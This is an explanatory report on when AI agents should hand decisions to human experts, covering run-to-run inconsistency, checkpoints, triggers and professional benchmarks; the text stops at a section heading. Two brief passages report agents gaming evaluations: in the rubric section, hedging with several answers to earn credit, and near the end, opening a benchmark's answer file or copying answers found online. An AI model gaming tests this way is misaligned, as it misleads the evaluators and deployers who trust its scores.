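# When AI agents should hand specialised decisions to human experts

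## What it means to hand an agent's decision to an expert

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools such as search engines and databases to carry out a task over several steps with limited supervision. Agents now do parts of the work of lawyers, doctors, analysts and engineers, and some of that work involves decisions that require professional training or a licence. Escalation means passing such a decision from the agent to a person. If an agent escalates too rarely, its errors get through, but escalating every decision would save people no work.

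In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat hospital tasks five times each without changing anything between runs. In one kind of task, the agent had to check a patient's magnesium and order a replacement if the last level was recent and low. On one run of a magnesium task, the agent requested one gram of medication. On another, with the same patient and instruction, it filed an observation, which records a measurement but provides no treatment. The test software never forwards orders, so no patient was at risk. The agents ran on small open models, and Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude only that such divergence happens, not how common it is. Still, a hospital that ran this agent once would see only one of the two outputs and wouldn't know the other was possible. This raises the question of who should decide whether the patient gets magnesium.

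Some decisions plainly belong with a clinician, but others are harder to assign. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three language models (plain models, not agents) to decide 500 disputes that had split panels of US appeal judges, putting each dispute to each model twenty times. On one dispute, about a Colorado law that denied records of criminal charges to people who wanted them for soliciting clients, GPT-4o gave its more common answer in 60% of runs and Claude 3.5 in 55%, while Gemini 1.5 split evenly. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the study and found no analysis unsound; the models had weighed the same arguments differently from run to run.

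Some specialised questions have no single right answer for an expert to supply. *Caveat Lector* (2024), on language models in legal practice, concedes that each lawyer asked might answer differently. But an expert can reason through a decision and take responsibility for it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench by the state's supreme court. The method was wrong regardless of the outcome. Agents have an advantage too, because people can measure a model's uncertainty and so choose when to rely on it, as *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues. This is harder with a lawyer, who can't give twenty fresh answers to the same question.

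The models in the legal study date from 2024, but newer ones also vary from run to run. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. Single runs of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the same model's majority verdict on 96.5% to 98.9% of items. This agreement is high, but picking the better of two chatbot answers is a different task from deciding a case that divided a court.

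### Who starts an escalation

In this report, an expert is a person with the training or licence to decide the kind of case at hand. A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person may have to make or approve a decision before work continues. A trigger is the condition that sends a case to that person.

Either the agent or the software around it can start an escalation. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) model an agent that makes a prediction, estimates the probability that it is correct, and then either acts on it or defers to a person. They observe that every tool call implicitly contains the same choice, since an agent that commits a change does so instead of asking someone. But that choice can vary between runs, like any other output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why agents behave unpredictably, describes a customer message that leads one run to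 ask a clarifying question, another to check the account, and another to recommend escalation. If only the agent can start escalations, chance partly determines which customers reach a person. A fixed rule in the surrounding software avoids this, but it can only react to features that its designers thought of.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also define the right answer as whatever the person would have preferred. This suits their data, which record human decisions on matters such as loan applications and comment moderation. But because this definition makes the person right in every case, the model cannot show whether escalation improves a decision when experts are wrong or disagree.

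### Three roles for the person

In an invented example, an agent reviews 1,000 contracts a week and decides whether a company can sign each one as it stands. A lawyer can take part in quite different ways. She may answer one question, such as whether the company accepts unlimited liability towards this supplier, and the agent then continues reviewing the contract. She may approve or reject the agent's finished decision. Or she may take over the case, read the contract herself and decide.

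Vendors classify these arrangements differently. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* separates approval, review and escalation, and reserves "escalation" for decisions on which the agent is uncertain; this report uses the term for all three roles. The research firm Gartner sorts agents by how much they may do alone. In its *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026), agents that advise can read but not write, and people carry out every action, while agents that act with approval need a person's explicit consent each time. Gartner warns that even advice can anchor the judgment of the people who read it. The risk is greatest for approvers because they start from the agent's conclusion, whereas a lawyer who takes over a contract can read it before she reads the agent's analysis.

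The hospital tests show how the two lighter roles can fail even when a clinician answers the agent's question correctly and the agent then files the order. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that agents sent orders to different addresses on the record server from run to run. When the researchers sent an identical service request to both kinds of address, the server created the order at one and returned an error at the other. The benchmark reports success to the agent in both cases, so an order based on the clinician's correct answer might never be created, and neither she nor the agent would know.

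Approval has a different weakness, which is that a doctor who only approves orders never sees the cases where the agent places no order. With the larger of the two models, at the higher of two temperatures (temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words), 43 tasks led to an order on at least one run. In 26 of those tasks, other runs produced no order. Some of these tasks rightly end without an order, but the doctor can't check whether that is so in a given case, because nothing reaches her.

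Having an expert take over the case closes both gaps but costs the most. It also requires that the expert have real power to decide. Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that companies must name the person responsible and let that person stop a decision without penalty. This is a consultant's opinion, unsupported by any study, but an approver who isn't allowed to refuse seems to serve no purpose.

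### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is how often an agent is right, and consistency is how often it reaches the same outcome again. Inconsistency here means that an agent reaches different outcomes on the same case, or on versions of the case that differ only in irrelevant ways. Two answers that differ only in wording count as the same outcome.

The invented contract workflow shows why the two need separate treatment. Suppose two agents each judge 80% of 1,000 contracts a week correctly, so each makes about 200 errors. Agent A is wrong about the same 200 contracts on every run. Agent B has an 80% chance of being right on each contract, independently on each run. The company now runs each agent twice and sends a lawyer every contract on which the two answers differ. With Agent B, the lawyer receives about 320 contracts, and about 40 errors go undetected because both runs were wrong. With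 Agent A, the lawyer receives no contracts, and all 200 errors go undetected.

| Case | What repeated runs give | What it suggests for escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Right and stable | The same correct answer | Let the agent act, and have an expert check a small random sample |
| Right on average but unstable | The correct answer on most runs, something else on the rest | Send the cases on which runs differ |
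| Wrong and stable | The same wrong answer | Reruns give no warning; compare the agent with experts, find the kind of case, and send all of that kind |
| Wrong and unstable | Various answers, mostly wrong | Have an expert take over the task; a majority vote would only choose among errors |

All four turn up in published tests. The smaller model in the hospital study passed every run of the ten tasks that asked for an observation, and filed the same entry each time. For the unstable but mostly right case there is a deployed agent that answers questions about product documentation. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, put 739 questions to it ten times each. It retrieved the correct page on 61.5% of runs. On 69.4% of questions it did so at least once, and on only 50.9% did it do so all ten times. The difference, 18.5% of the questions, consists of cases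 that the agent can handle and sometimes does not. (Finding the right page is only a stand-in for a right answer, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.)

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency is not a reliable sign that it is right. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) repeatedly put the same 30 questions about contracts to several models. One model answered 24 of them consistently but got three of those wrong, and another answered 25 consistently but got four of those wrong. Someone who compared only the spread of scores would also prefer the model Doubao to a Qwen model on an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software. Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs, while the Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

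On 22 of the 43 tasks where the larger hospital model placed orders, it was both wrong and unstable. Its orders differed between runs, but the benchmark gave it the same failing mark every time. A score can also hide instability when the overall result looks fine. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero. The same model won overall every time, but the verdict on 10 of the 50 prompts varied between runs. That variation matters less to a company choosing between the two models than to a person whose case is one of the ten.

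### Where to put a checkpoint and what sets it off

ITmedia (2026), a Japanese trade publisher, summarises a Gartner note entitled *How to Apply Human Checkpoints Across AI Agent Workflows*, which distinguishes four places for a checkpoint:

- Before an action. The agent sets out what it intends to do and waits for explicit approval. Every approval costs time and labour, so this place suits only actions whose errors would cost more than the delay.
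- Mid-task. The agent pauses when something is unclear, gets an answer and continues, which is cheaper than repairing a finished mistake.
- Before release. The output exists, but a person reviews it before it reaches a customer, a record or another system. This keeps work moving, provided that the software can reliably hold the output back.
- By sampling afterwards. People review a share of completed cases to notice when performance drifts. This stretches the word checkpoint, as the work has already gone on.

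*Build human checkpoints into the workflow*, by the software company GitLab, argues that the most useful human checkpoint is a review of the agent's plan, because the approach and its assumptions are fixed by the time code exists. It is a vendor's guide and includes no measurements, but research on where runs of the same task diverge gives its argument some support. In three of the four combinations of model and temperature that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, most of the tasks whose runs diverged did so at the agent's first turn. Gupta and colleagues traced 43.9% of differing pairs of answers to the search stage, and 20.1% to just the number of searches the agent launched at the first step.

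I would not expect a reviewer to spot that three searches will end differently from four.

Plan review also misses problems that arise later, which a check before release can catch. In another 18.0% of the differing pairs, the difference arose only when the agent wrote its answer. These included 185 pairs whose answers flatly contradicted each other after identical searches.

Stopping every case at a checkpoint would soon exhaust the experts, so each checkpoint needs a trigger. ITmedia's summary lists five kinds of trigger, and the right-hand column applies them to the invented contract workflow.

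| Trigger | What sets it off | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The model or the software signals doubt | Two runs judge the same contract differently |
| Reserved subject | Policy gives the subject to a person, however confident the agent appears | The contract settles a lawsuit |
| Limit of authority | The agent attempts something outside its permissions | The agent tries to accept new terms in the company's name |
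| Value at stake | The effect on the business passes a preset limit | The contract is worth more than €1 million |
| Random sample | The software draws a fixed share of completed cases | 20 of the week's 1,000 contracts |

Only the uncertainty trigger depends on an estimate of whether a particular decision is wrong. When that estimate is good, this trigger catches errors with the fewest expert reviews of the five, but it can't catch the errors of an agent that is confidently and repeatedly mistaken. Reserved subjects and value limits catch such errors, but they also send experts many cases that the agent would have judged correctly. The random sample prevents hardly any errors by itself. If 200 of the 1,000 invented contracts are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain about four of them. The sample is useful as evidence because it includes cases that no other trigger selects.

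### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a machine that may decline to answer is much older than language models. C. K. Chow studied it in the 1950s for recognising printed characters, and in 1970 he published an analysis of the tradeoff between errors and refusals. Under his rule, the machine declines whenever the probability that its best answer is correct falls below a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces errors but increases refusals. As *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out, Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people seldom have in practice. Later work by Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) surveys applications of the idea, including biometric checks and the diagnosis of liver disease. Chow's analysis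 assigns a penalty to each refusal but doesn't address who handles the case next. In learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed, the system considers both its own chance of error and how well the expert is likely to do.

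## Finding the tasks where agents fall short of experts

Sending a contract to a lawyer when she is likely to do better than the agent requires evidence of where she does better. Published tests provide some, mostly for standard tasks in finance, law and consulting. But their headline figures measure different things, and some of the best-known tests do not score experts.

### Preferences, rubrics and passes

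One way to compare an agent with an expert is a blind preference test, in which a grader picks the better of their two pieces of work on the same task without knowing who made which. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in October 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations, relied on experts who compared work in pairs. Blind comparison suits tasks with no single right answer, because graders needn't spell out what makes a memo good. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, object that it costs too much to scale up and is hard to reproduce. A preference is also only relative, so if an agent and a lawyer both overlook a clause on unlimited liability, the agent can win with a memo that nobody should rely on.

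A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria, ideally written by practitioners, each of which the work meets or fails. A program, a person or a language model then checks the work against the list (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Work Agents*). In the invented contract workflow, a rubric might require the agent to find the liability clause, notice a later amendment that removes the cap, and advise against signing. Graders can reuse the list, but work earns credit only for what the rubric's writers thought to include. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had been raising their scores by giving several answers where only one was right. The criteria checked whether the correct answer appeared, so hedging raised the chance of a pass, even though a banker usually has to pick one set of numbers.

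The strictest method is all-or-nothing passing, in which work passes only if it meets every required criterion. This pass rate is the most useful figure for deciding when to escalate, since a contract review that gets only the liability clause wrong still leaves the company exposed. It also depends heavily on the number of criteria. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each criterion passes 89% of tasks with four criteria and 54% of tasks with twenty. Pass rates from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even when both cover the same profession.

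### How partial credit hides failure

MBABench-2.0, which Poeltl and colleagues released in October 2026, shows how much partial credit an agent can earn without passing. They had more than 20 agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. Their rubric has 129 criteria, from correct results to right-aligned numbers. To pass, a workbook must have every answer correct and break only a few of the other rules.

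Poeltl and colleagues allow each workbook a few violations because a language model does most of the grading, and it wrongly faults about 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook satisfies. The model judges 109 criteria, so if no violations were allowed, a flawless workbook would pass only about 14% of the time. With the allowance, it passes 94.6% of the time. The model also misses some real faults, so the researchers treat the pass rate as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks.

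The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks, and many agents passed none. Their weighted scores look much better, but an agent that returned the input file unchanged would score around 50%, because many criteria concern structure and format that the file already has. Correct final results carry only 10.4% of the weight, so a workbook with the wrong valuation could still score almost 90%. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 86.9%, 88.3% and 90.1% at three levels of reasoning effort. The scores of working agents cluster in the upper half of the scale, and a manager who saw only those scores would think most of these agents were close to professional standard.

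Partial credit can change which agent ranks higher. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, another set of 122 professional tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a higher partial-credit score than Claude Opus 5.5 (73.1% against 71.6%), but Opus passed slightly more tasks (43.4% against 42.6%).

Poeltl and colleagues also examined every workbook with wrong results. In 44% of them, the agent had misread the instructions, for instance by paying a full monthly salary twice a month. In another 28%, the agent lacked professional judgment. One agent, for example, compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. These two causes account for 85% of the wrong workbooks from the Claude and GPT agents. This suggests asking an expert to settle what the instructions mean and which accounting convention applies before the agent builds the workbook,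 since the stronger agents seldom make mistakes when building it.

Comparing the agents' answers would not have exposed all of these errors. One question asked for a cash-flow movement, which was 26.4 million, but seven agents reported the balance of 933.6 million. The agents' own checks did not help much either. On one task, Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average.

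None of this measures the gap between agents and experts, because Poeltl and colleagues give no human pass rate. They argue that the rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had, and whether a colleague reviewed their work first. They are right that no single figure would settle the comparison, but a company choosing between an agent and its own analysts has already fixed those conditions and can measure its analysts' pass rate.

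### Banking, consulting and law

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. It comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells evaluations and training data. Teams of professionals first spent five to ten days on a simulated project, playing roles such as partner or associate and producing emails, spreadsheets and slides. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can solve only by using those files. In one, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. The tasks have about four criteria each, and an agent must meet all of them to pass.

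Vidgen and colleagues checked their tasks, rubrics and time estimates by having experts who had not worked on the tasks redo 96 of them from scratch. The experts took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. A tenth of the tasks had minor faults, which the team fixed. The exercise gives no expert pass rate to compare with the agents'.

In January 2026, the best agent passed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt, and the best result in each profession was between 22.7% and 27.3%. Each agent tried each task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of tasks at least once, but no agent passed more than 13.4% of tasks on all eight attempts (pass^8).

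Those results are now out of date. On 22 November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. Some of the rise comes from changes to the test. Mercor released version 1.1 in September with only 240 tasks, and Bennett and colleagues revised the files so that every task has one answer that an agent can find. They acknowledge that clearer tasks raised scores overall, even though hedged answers no longer earn credit. Models had also improved on the original version. Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* gives that model 49.6%, though hedging may have inflated some of the scores on that version.

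Bennett and colleagues report consistency over four attempts instead of eight, which is an easier standard to meet. GPT-6 Astra did best in September, passing 56.3% of tasks on all four. The researchers trace part of the variation between runs to whether an agent looks for instructions in the project's emails and chats. The same model would find and untangle them on one run and never look on another. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched those messages on only about 15% of runs, but did markedly better on the runs when they searched. A company can check the log to see whether an agent opened the emails, so it could hand the task to an expert when the agent hasn't, or make the search compulsory.

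The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37.7% of the original tasks on a single attempt, but its results on most tasks were the same from one attempt to the next. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports that Sol passed 28% of the tasks on all four attempts and failed 51% on all four, with mixed results on only 99 of the 480. Another run was therefore unlikely to help on half the tasks, and the practical problem is to recognise such tasks in advance.

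Profession is a crude way to sort tasks. Gemini 4 Argon's scores of 76.7% in law and 81.9% in banking are among the best results by job in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. Since each job has 80 tasks, the model's overall score implies about 89% in consulting.

Legal tasks can differ greatly, as a second benchmark shows. Harvey LAB has 1,749 tasks from 24 practice areas and grades finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. Argon has the top score on this benchmark too, but it is 27.4%, compared with 76.7% on the first. Because the model is the same, the gap must come from the tasks, the grading and the software around the model. Neither score measures how well Argon would judge the supply contracts of the company in the invented example.

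### Where agents come close to experts

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Mercor's GDPval table at 88.3%. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that this is a mean score from a language model that grades 213 of the tasks, with four runs of each, so it doesn't measure how often experts preferred the agent's work. It also doesn't measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on 132 further tasks that experts wrote for Mercor. These tasks may be harder, or models may have become too familiar with the public ones.

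*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores human and agent work on the same scale. Wang and colleagues took 20 documents by finance professionals in China, including a quarterly fund report, and had three agents produce the same kind of document from a prompt. Four language models graded the results. A rubric based on each professional's own document would have almost guaranteed that the professional won, so Wang and colleagues drew the criteria from other documents of the same type.

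The human documents averaged 73.7 out of 100, against 70.3 for Codex, 70.2 for Qoder and 69.6 for Claude Code. With only 20 tasks, the margins of error overlap, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the difference is real. If the three agents and the humans had been equally good, an agent would have had the highest score on about 15 of the 20 tasks; one did on 12. Overall, the agents and humans seem roughly equal, though language models, not practitioners, graded the work.

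Even when an agent matches human experts overall, there is a narrower case for escalation. The human documents did better on data accuracy and compliance, while Qoder did better on analytical depth and risk disclosure. A firm that uses such an agent gains little from having an analyst rewrite the whole report, but it may gain more from having someone check the figures and regulatory statements before release, because a wrong figure in a published fund report can do more harm than a shallow paragraph.

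The same reasoning applies to the consulting tasks in APEX-Agents, where the best agent, Gemini 4 Neon, had a pass rate of 95.3%. An expert who reviewed all its work would read about twenty sound pieces for each faulty one. Without a pass rate for experts, we can't tell whether the agent does better than a consultant would, but reviewing everything looks hard to justify unless errors are very expensive. It would still make sense for experts to handle reserved subjects and work above a value limit, and to check a random sample of the rest.

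Open-ended research looks very different. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different answer. Still, the agents completed the work that software can test and failed on the part that needed a researcher to assess it. A team that saw only working code and finished experiments would have had little reason to consult an expert.

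### Testing an agent on one's own cases

A company can learn more from 200 of its own cases than from a leaderboard. In the invented contract workflow, it would start by drawing contracts at random from the past few months, including those that looked easy. It can draw extra contracts of any important but rare type, then correct for the oversampling when it calculates the average. Contracts that someone has already complained about make a poor sample because they show where the agent fails but not how often.

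Lawyers then judge the same contracts from the same documents, without seeing the agent's answers, because those answers could influence their judgment. At least some contracts should go to two lawyers, because experts make mistakes and disagree. The agent must run exactly as it would in daily use. Poeltl and colleagues found that the same model's pass rate varied drastically between software products, so testing the model alone can mislead.

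Next, a lawyer who took no part grades both sets of answers, with the names removed, against criteria the company set beforehand. Agents often write in a recognisable style, so putting every answer into one standard form helps keep the grading blind. The grader should mark which criteria are essential and record whether each answer passes, so that tidy formatting can't make up for a missed clause.

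Finally, the company splits the results by type of case. It should choose types that the software can recognise before anyone decides the case, such as the kind of contract, its value or whether it has an amendment. A category like "contracts with a subtle problem" can't be used as a trigger, even if it fits the errors perfectly. The table gives invented results for a random sample of 200 contracts.

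| Type of contract (invented) | Number | Agent right | Lawyer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal on standard terms | 100 | 95 | 92 |
| New supplier agreement | 60 | 48 | 52 |
| Settlement of a dispute | 40 | 17 | 34 |
| All contracts | 200 | 160 (80%) | 178 (89%) |

On average the lawyers are nine percentage points better. This suggests that they could help, but doesn't show which contracts to send them. If the company sent them 40 contracts picked at random, it could expect about four more correct decisions. If it sent them the 40 settlements, it would gain 17 and reach 177 correct decisions, one fewer than if lawyers had judged all 200 contracts. Sending them the renewals as well would reduce the total by three.

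The groups are small, so the results are uncertain. The agent's success rate on settlements, 17 out of 40, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The gap with the lawyers is too large for that error to explain, but the agent's lead of three contracts on renewals could easily be chance. The company should test the agent on more renewals before it stops lawyers from reviewing them altogether.

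The new supplier agreements are the difficult group. The agent got 12 of the 60 wrong and the lawyers got eight wrong, so sending all 60 to a lawyer would gain only four correct decisions. Sending only the agent's 12 errors could gain anywhere from four, if the lawyers got eight of those same contracts wrong, to 12, if they got them all right. The totals in the table don't show how many contracts both got wrong, so the company needs to keep the result for each contract. It also needs a way to tell those 12 from the other 48 before it knows the answers.

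## Measuring how inconsistent an agent is

In the invented test of 200 contracts, the agent judged each contract only once, so the company can't tell whether the agent would make the same mistake on a supplier agreement again. The company needs to know this before it can choose a remedy, and it can find out by running the agent repeatedly on cases that experts have already judged.

### The test in three steps

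1. Run each case several times with nothing changed. The software should restore all records between runs so that the agent doesn't come across its own earlier work.
2. Run each case again with the instruction reworded. "Can the company sign this contract as it stands?" might become "ok to sign as is? thx".
3. Run each case again with irrelevant details altered, such as the supplier's name, the order of the attachments or the format of the dates.

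Before the first run, someone has to decide what counts as the same outcome. For contracts, "sign" and "don't sign" may be enough, but a company that also cares about the reason for a refusal needs finer categories and will usually see more disagreement between runs. Language models tend to answer at length, so after each legal analysis Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked the model to name the party that should win, and compared only those answers.

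Repeated runs are still necessary at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several remaining sources of variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order can change with the load on the server. When two words are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and that word may affect the rest of the run. It therefore makes sense to spread the runs over different hours and days.

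Answers that change after a rewording may have changed for other reasons. If 30 of the 200 contracts get different answers on two runs with nothing changed, then 30 changes after a rewording are no evidence that the wording matters. The answers should also be compared contract by contract, because changes that cancel out don't affect overall accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent could score 1 even if the rewording made ten correct decisions wrong, as long as it also corrected ten others.

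An expert should read the rewordings too, because a small change of phrase can change the case. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to write theirs. In one of their samples, a traveller who "would like to depart after 11 AM" becomes one who does not want to leave any earlier. That sample came from a stronger setting than the one used for their main results. An agent that refuses to book a 10:30 flight after this change is following the new instruction.

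### What to calculate from the runs

Let p be the probability that the agent gets a given case right on one run, and suppose the runs are independent. The probability that it succeeds at least once in k runs, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The probability that it succeeds on all k runs, pass^k, is p^k. A test reports the average of each over all its cases. More runs raise pass@k and lower pass^k. A high pass@k is useful when there is a way to pick out a correct run, such as automatic tests for computer code. Picking out a correct run on a contract would take a lawyer, so pass^k is the safer guide for contracts.

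Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task. The score is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task on which it succeeds half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Two runs of the same task end differently with probability 2p(1 − p), so a consistency of 0.80 means that one run succeeds and the other fails in 10% of pairs.

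The two invented agents that each judge 80% of 1,000 contracts correctly show how far these figures can differ when the averages don't.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on one run | 100% on 800 contracts, 0% on 200 | 80% on every contract |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

If Agent A's 200 failures are exactly the contracts that settle a dispute, the company can send every settlement to a lawyer and the agent will make no errors on the rest. With Agent B, sending the 200 settlements to a lawyer removes only about 40 errors, as does sending any other 200 contracts. Choosing which types of contract go to a lawyer therefore helps only with Agent A, and only if its failures share a feature that the software can recognise.

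Real agents lie between the two. GPT-5.6 Sol is nearer to Agent A, because its results on most of Mercor's tasks didn't change between attempts.

Five runs on a single contract aren't enough to distinguish such agents. Agent B would judge about 328 of the 1,000 contracts correctly five times in a row, and these would look just as safe as the ones Agent A always gets right. On a sixth run, Agent B would get about a fifth of them wrong. A small number of runs also inflates the consistency score. With five runs, Agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that tossed a coin on every contract would score about 0.20. The corrected score is the original score times the number of runs, minus 1, all divided by the number of runs minus 1.

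Another common measure, the share of cases whose answer changes at least once, rises with the number of runs. If an agent gives its usual answer to a case 95% of the time, five runs would show a change in 23% of tests, and twenty runs in 64%. Shares from studies with different numbers of runs therefore can't be compared directly.

Outcome consistency also measures only whether each run succeeds or fails, so the hospital agents that placed different wrong orders on different runs would count as perfectly consistent. The agreement score avoids this problem by measuring the share of repeated runs on one case that give the most common answer. An agent that answers "sign" on three runs out of five scores 60%. A company can calculate the score without knowing the correct answer, so it works for new contracts as well as old ones.

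### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require searching the web and handling files to find short factual answers. They also worked on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

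The paper describes running each task five times unchanged and with five rewordings that imitate hurried typing. In further tests, the researchers renamed data fields, changed date formats, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. Their dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks.

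| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Part of the contrast arises because their overall reliability score includes robustness to tool faults, where most agents were already close to the maximum.

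The paper also describes outcome consistency as low for every model. Scores on the dashboard range from 0.55, which means that one run succeeded and the other failed in at least 22% of pairs of runs, to 0.87, which means that this happened in at least 6%. Strong agents do slightly better on the dashboard than the paper's wording suggests, as the four most accurate score between 0.81 and 0.87 and the other eleven between 0.55 and 0.80. But accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency. GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study, has an accuracy of 71.1% and a consistency score of only 0.71.

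A weak agent can be consistent because it keeps failing. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795, while its *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists 20.5% and 0.761. These numbers fit three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. If there were three, GPT-5.2 got the same result every time on 20 of the 26 tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku did so on 19, mostly by failing. The agent ranked most consistent in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* completes only 34.7% of the tasks.

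The same agent can also be much more consistent on one kind of work than on another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. The score combines outcomes, steps taken and resources used. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that such gaps come from differences in how structured the tasks are. An airline agent has a limited set of actions, and a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid sequences. An agent doing web research may read a question slightly differently, start a different search and never return to the original one. Reviewing a standard renewal is probably more like the airline tasks, and researching an unfamiliar point of law more like GAIA. A company should therefore measure an agent's consistency separately for each type of work.

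Agents also varied in how they reached their answers, choosing similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders. This matters little if only the decision counts, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

An agent's stated confidence can be a poor guide to which cases are doubtful, though asking for it takes less computation than running the agent five times. Calibration, how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, with Claude models the strongest. Discrimination, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.80 for calibration and 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.50 is no better than chance. Its confidence is therefore a fair indication of how often it succeeds overall, but barely helps identify which tasks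 it failed.

*New Paper*, an earlier post that presented the project's preprint, gave lower figures for outcome consistency, between 30% and 75%. The researchers later found a mistake in their formula, which had scored a task zero unless all its runs ended the same way. They also discovered that agents could open a file containing the answers to the GAIA tasks, that a file path revealed the benchmark's name, and that some agents went straight to copies of the answers online. The researchers closed these routes to the answers for the final version. A company that tests an agent on old contracts has the same problem if the agent can search the folder containing the lawyers' decisions.

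Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for general claims about agents, and they used only one software setup for each. They also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so agents run at higher temperatures may vary more. Neither benchmark requires professional judgment. People typically answer over 90% of GAIA questions correctly, and agents find them difficult because they take many steps. These results don't show whether agents are equally inconsistent on questions that divide experts, but there is evidence on this from law and medicine.

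### Hard legal questions

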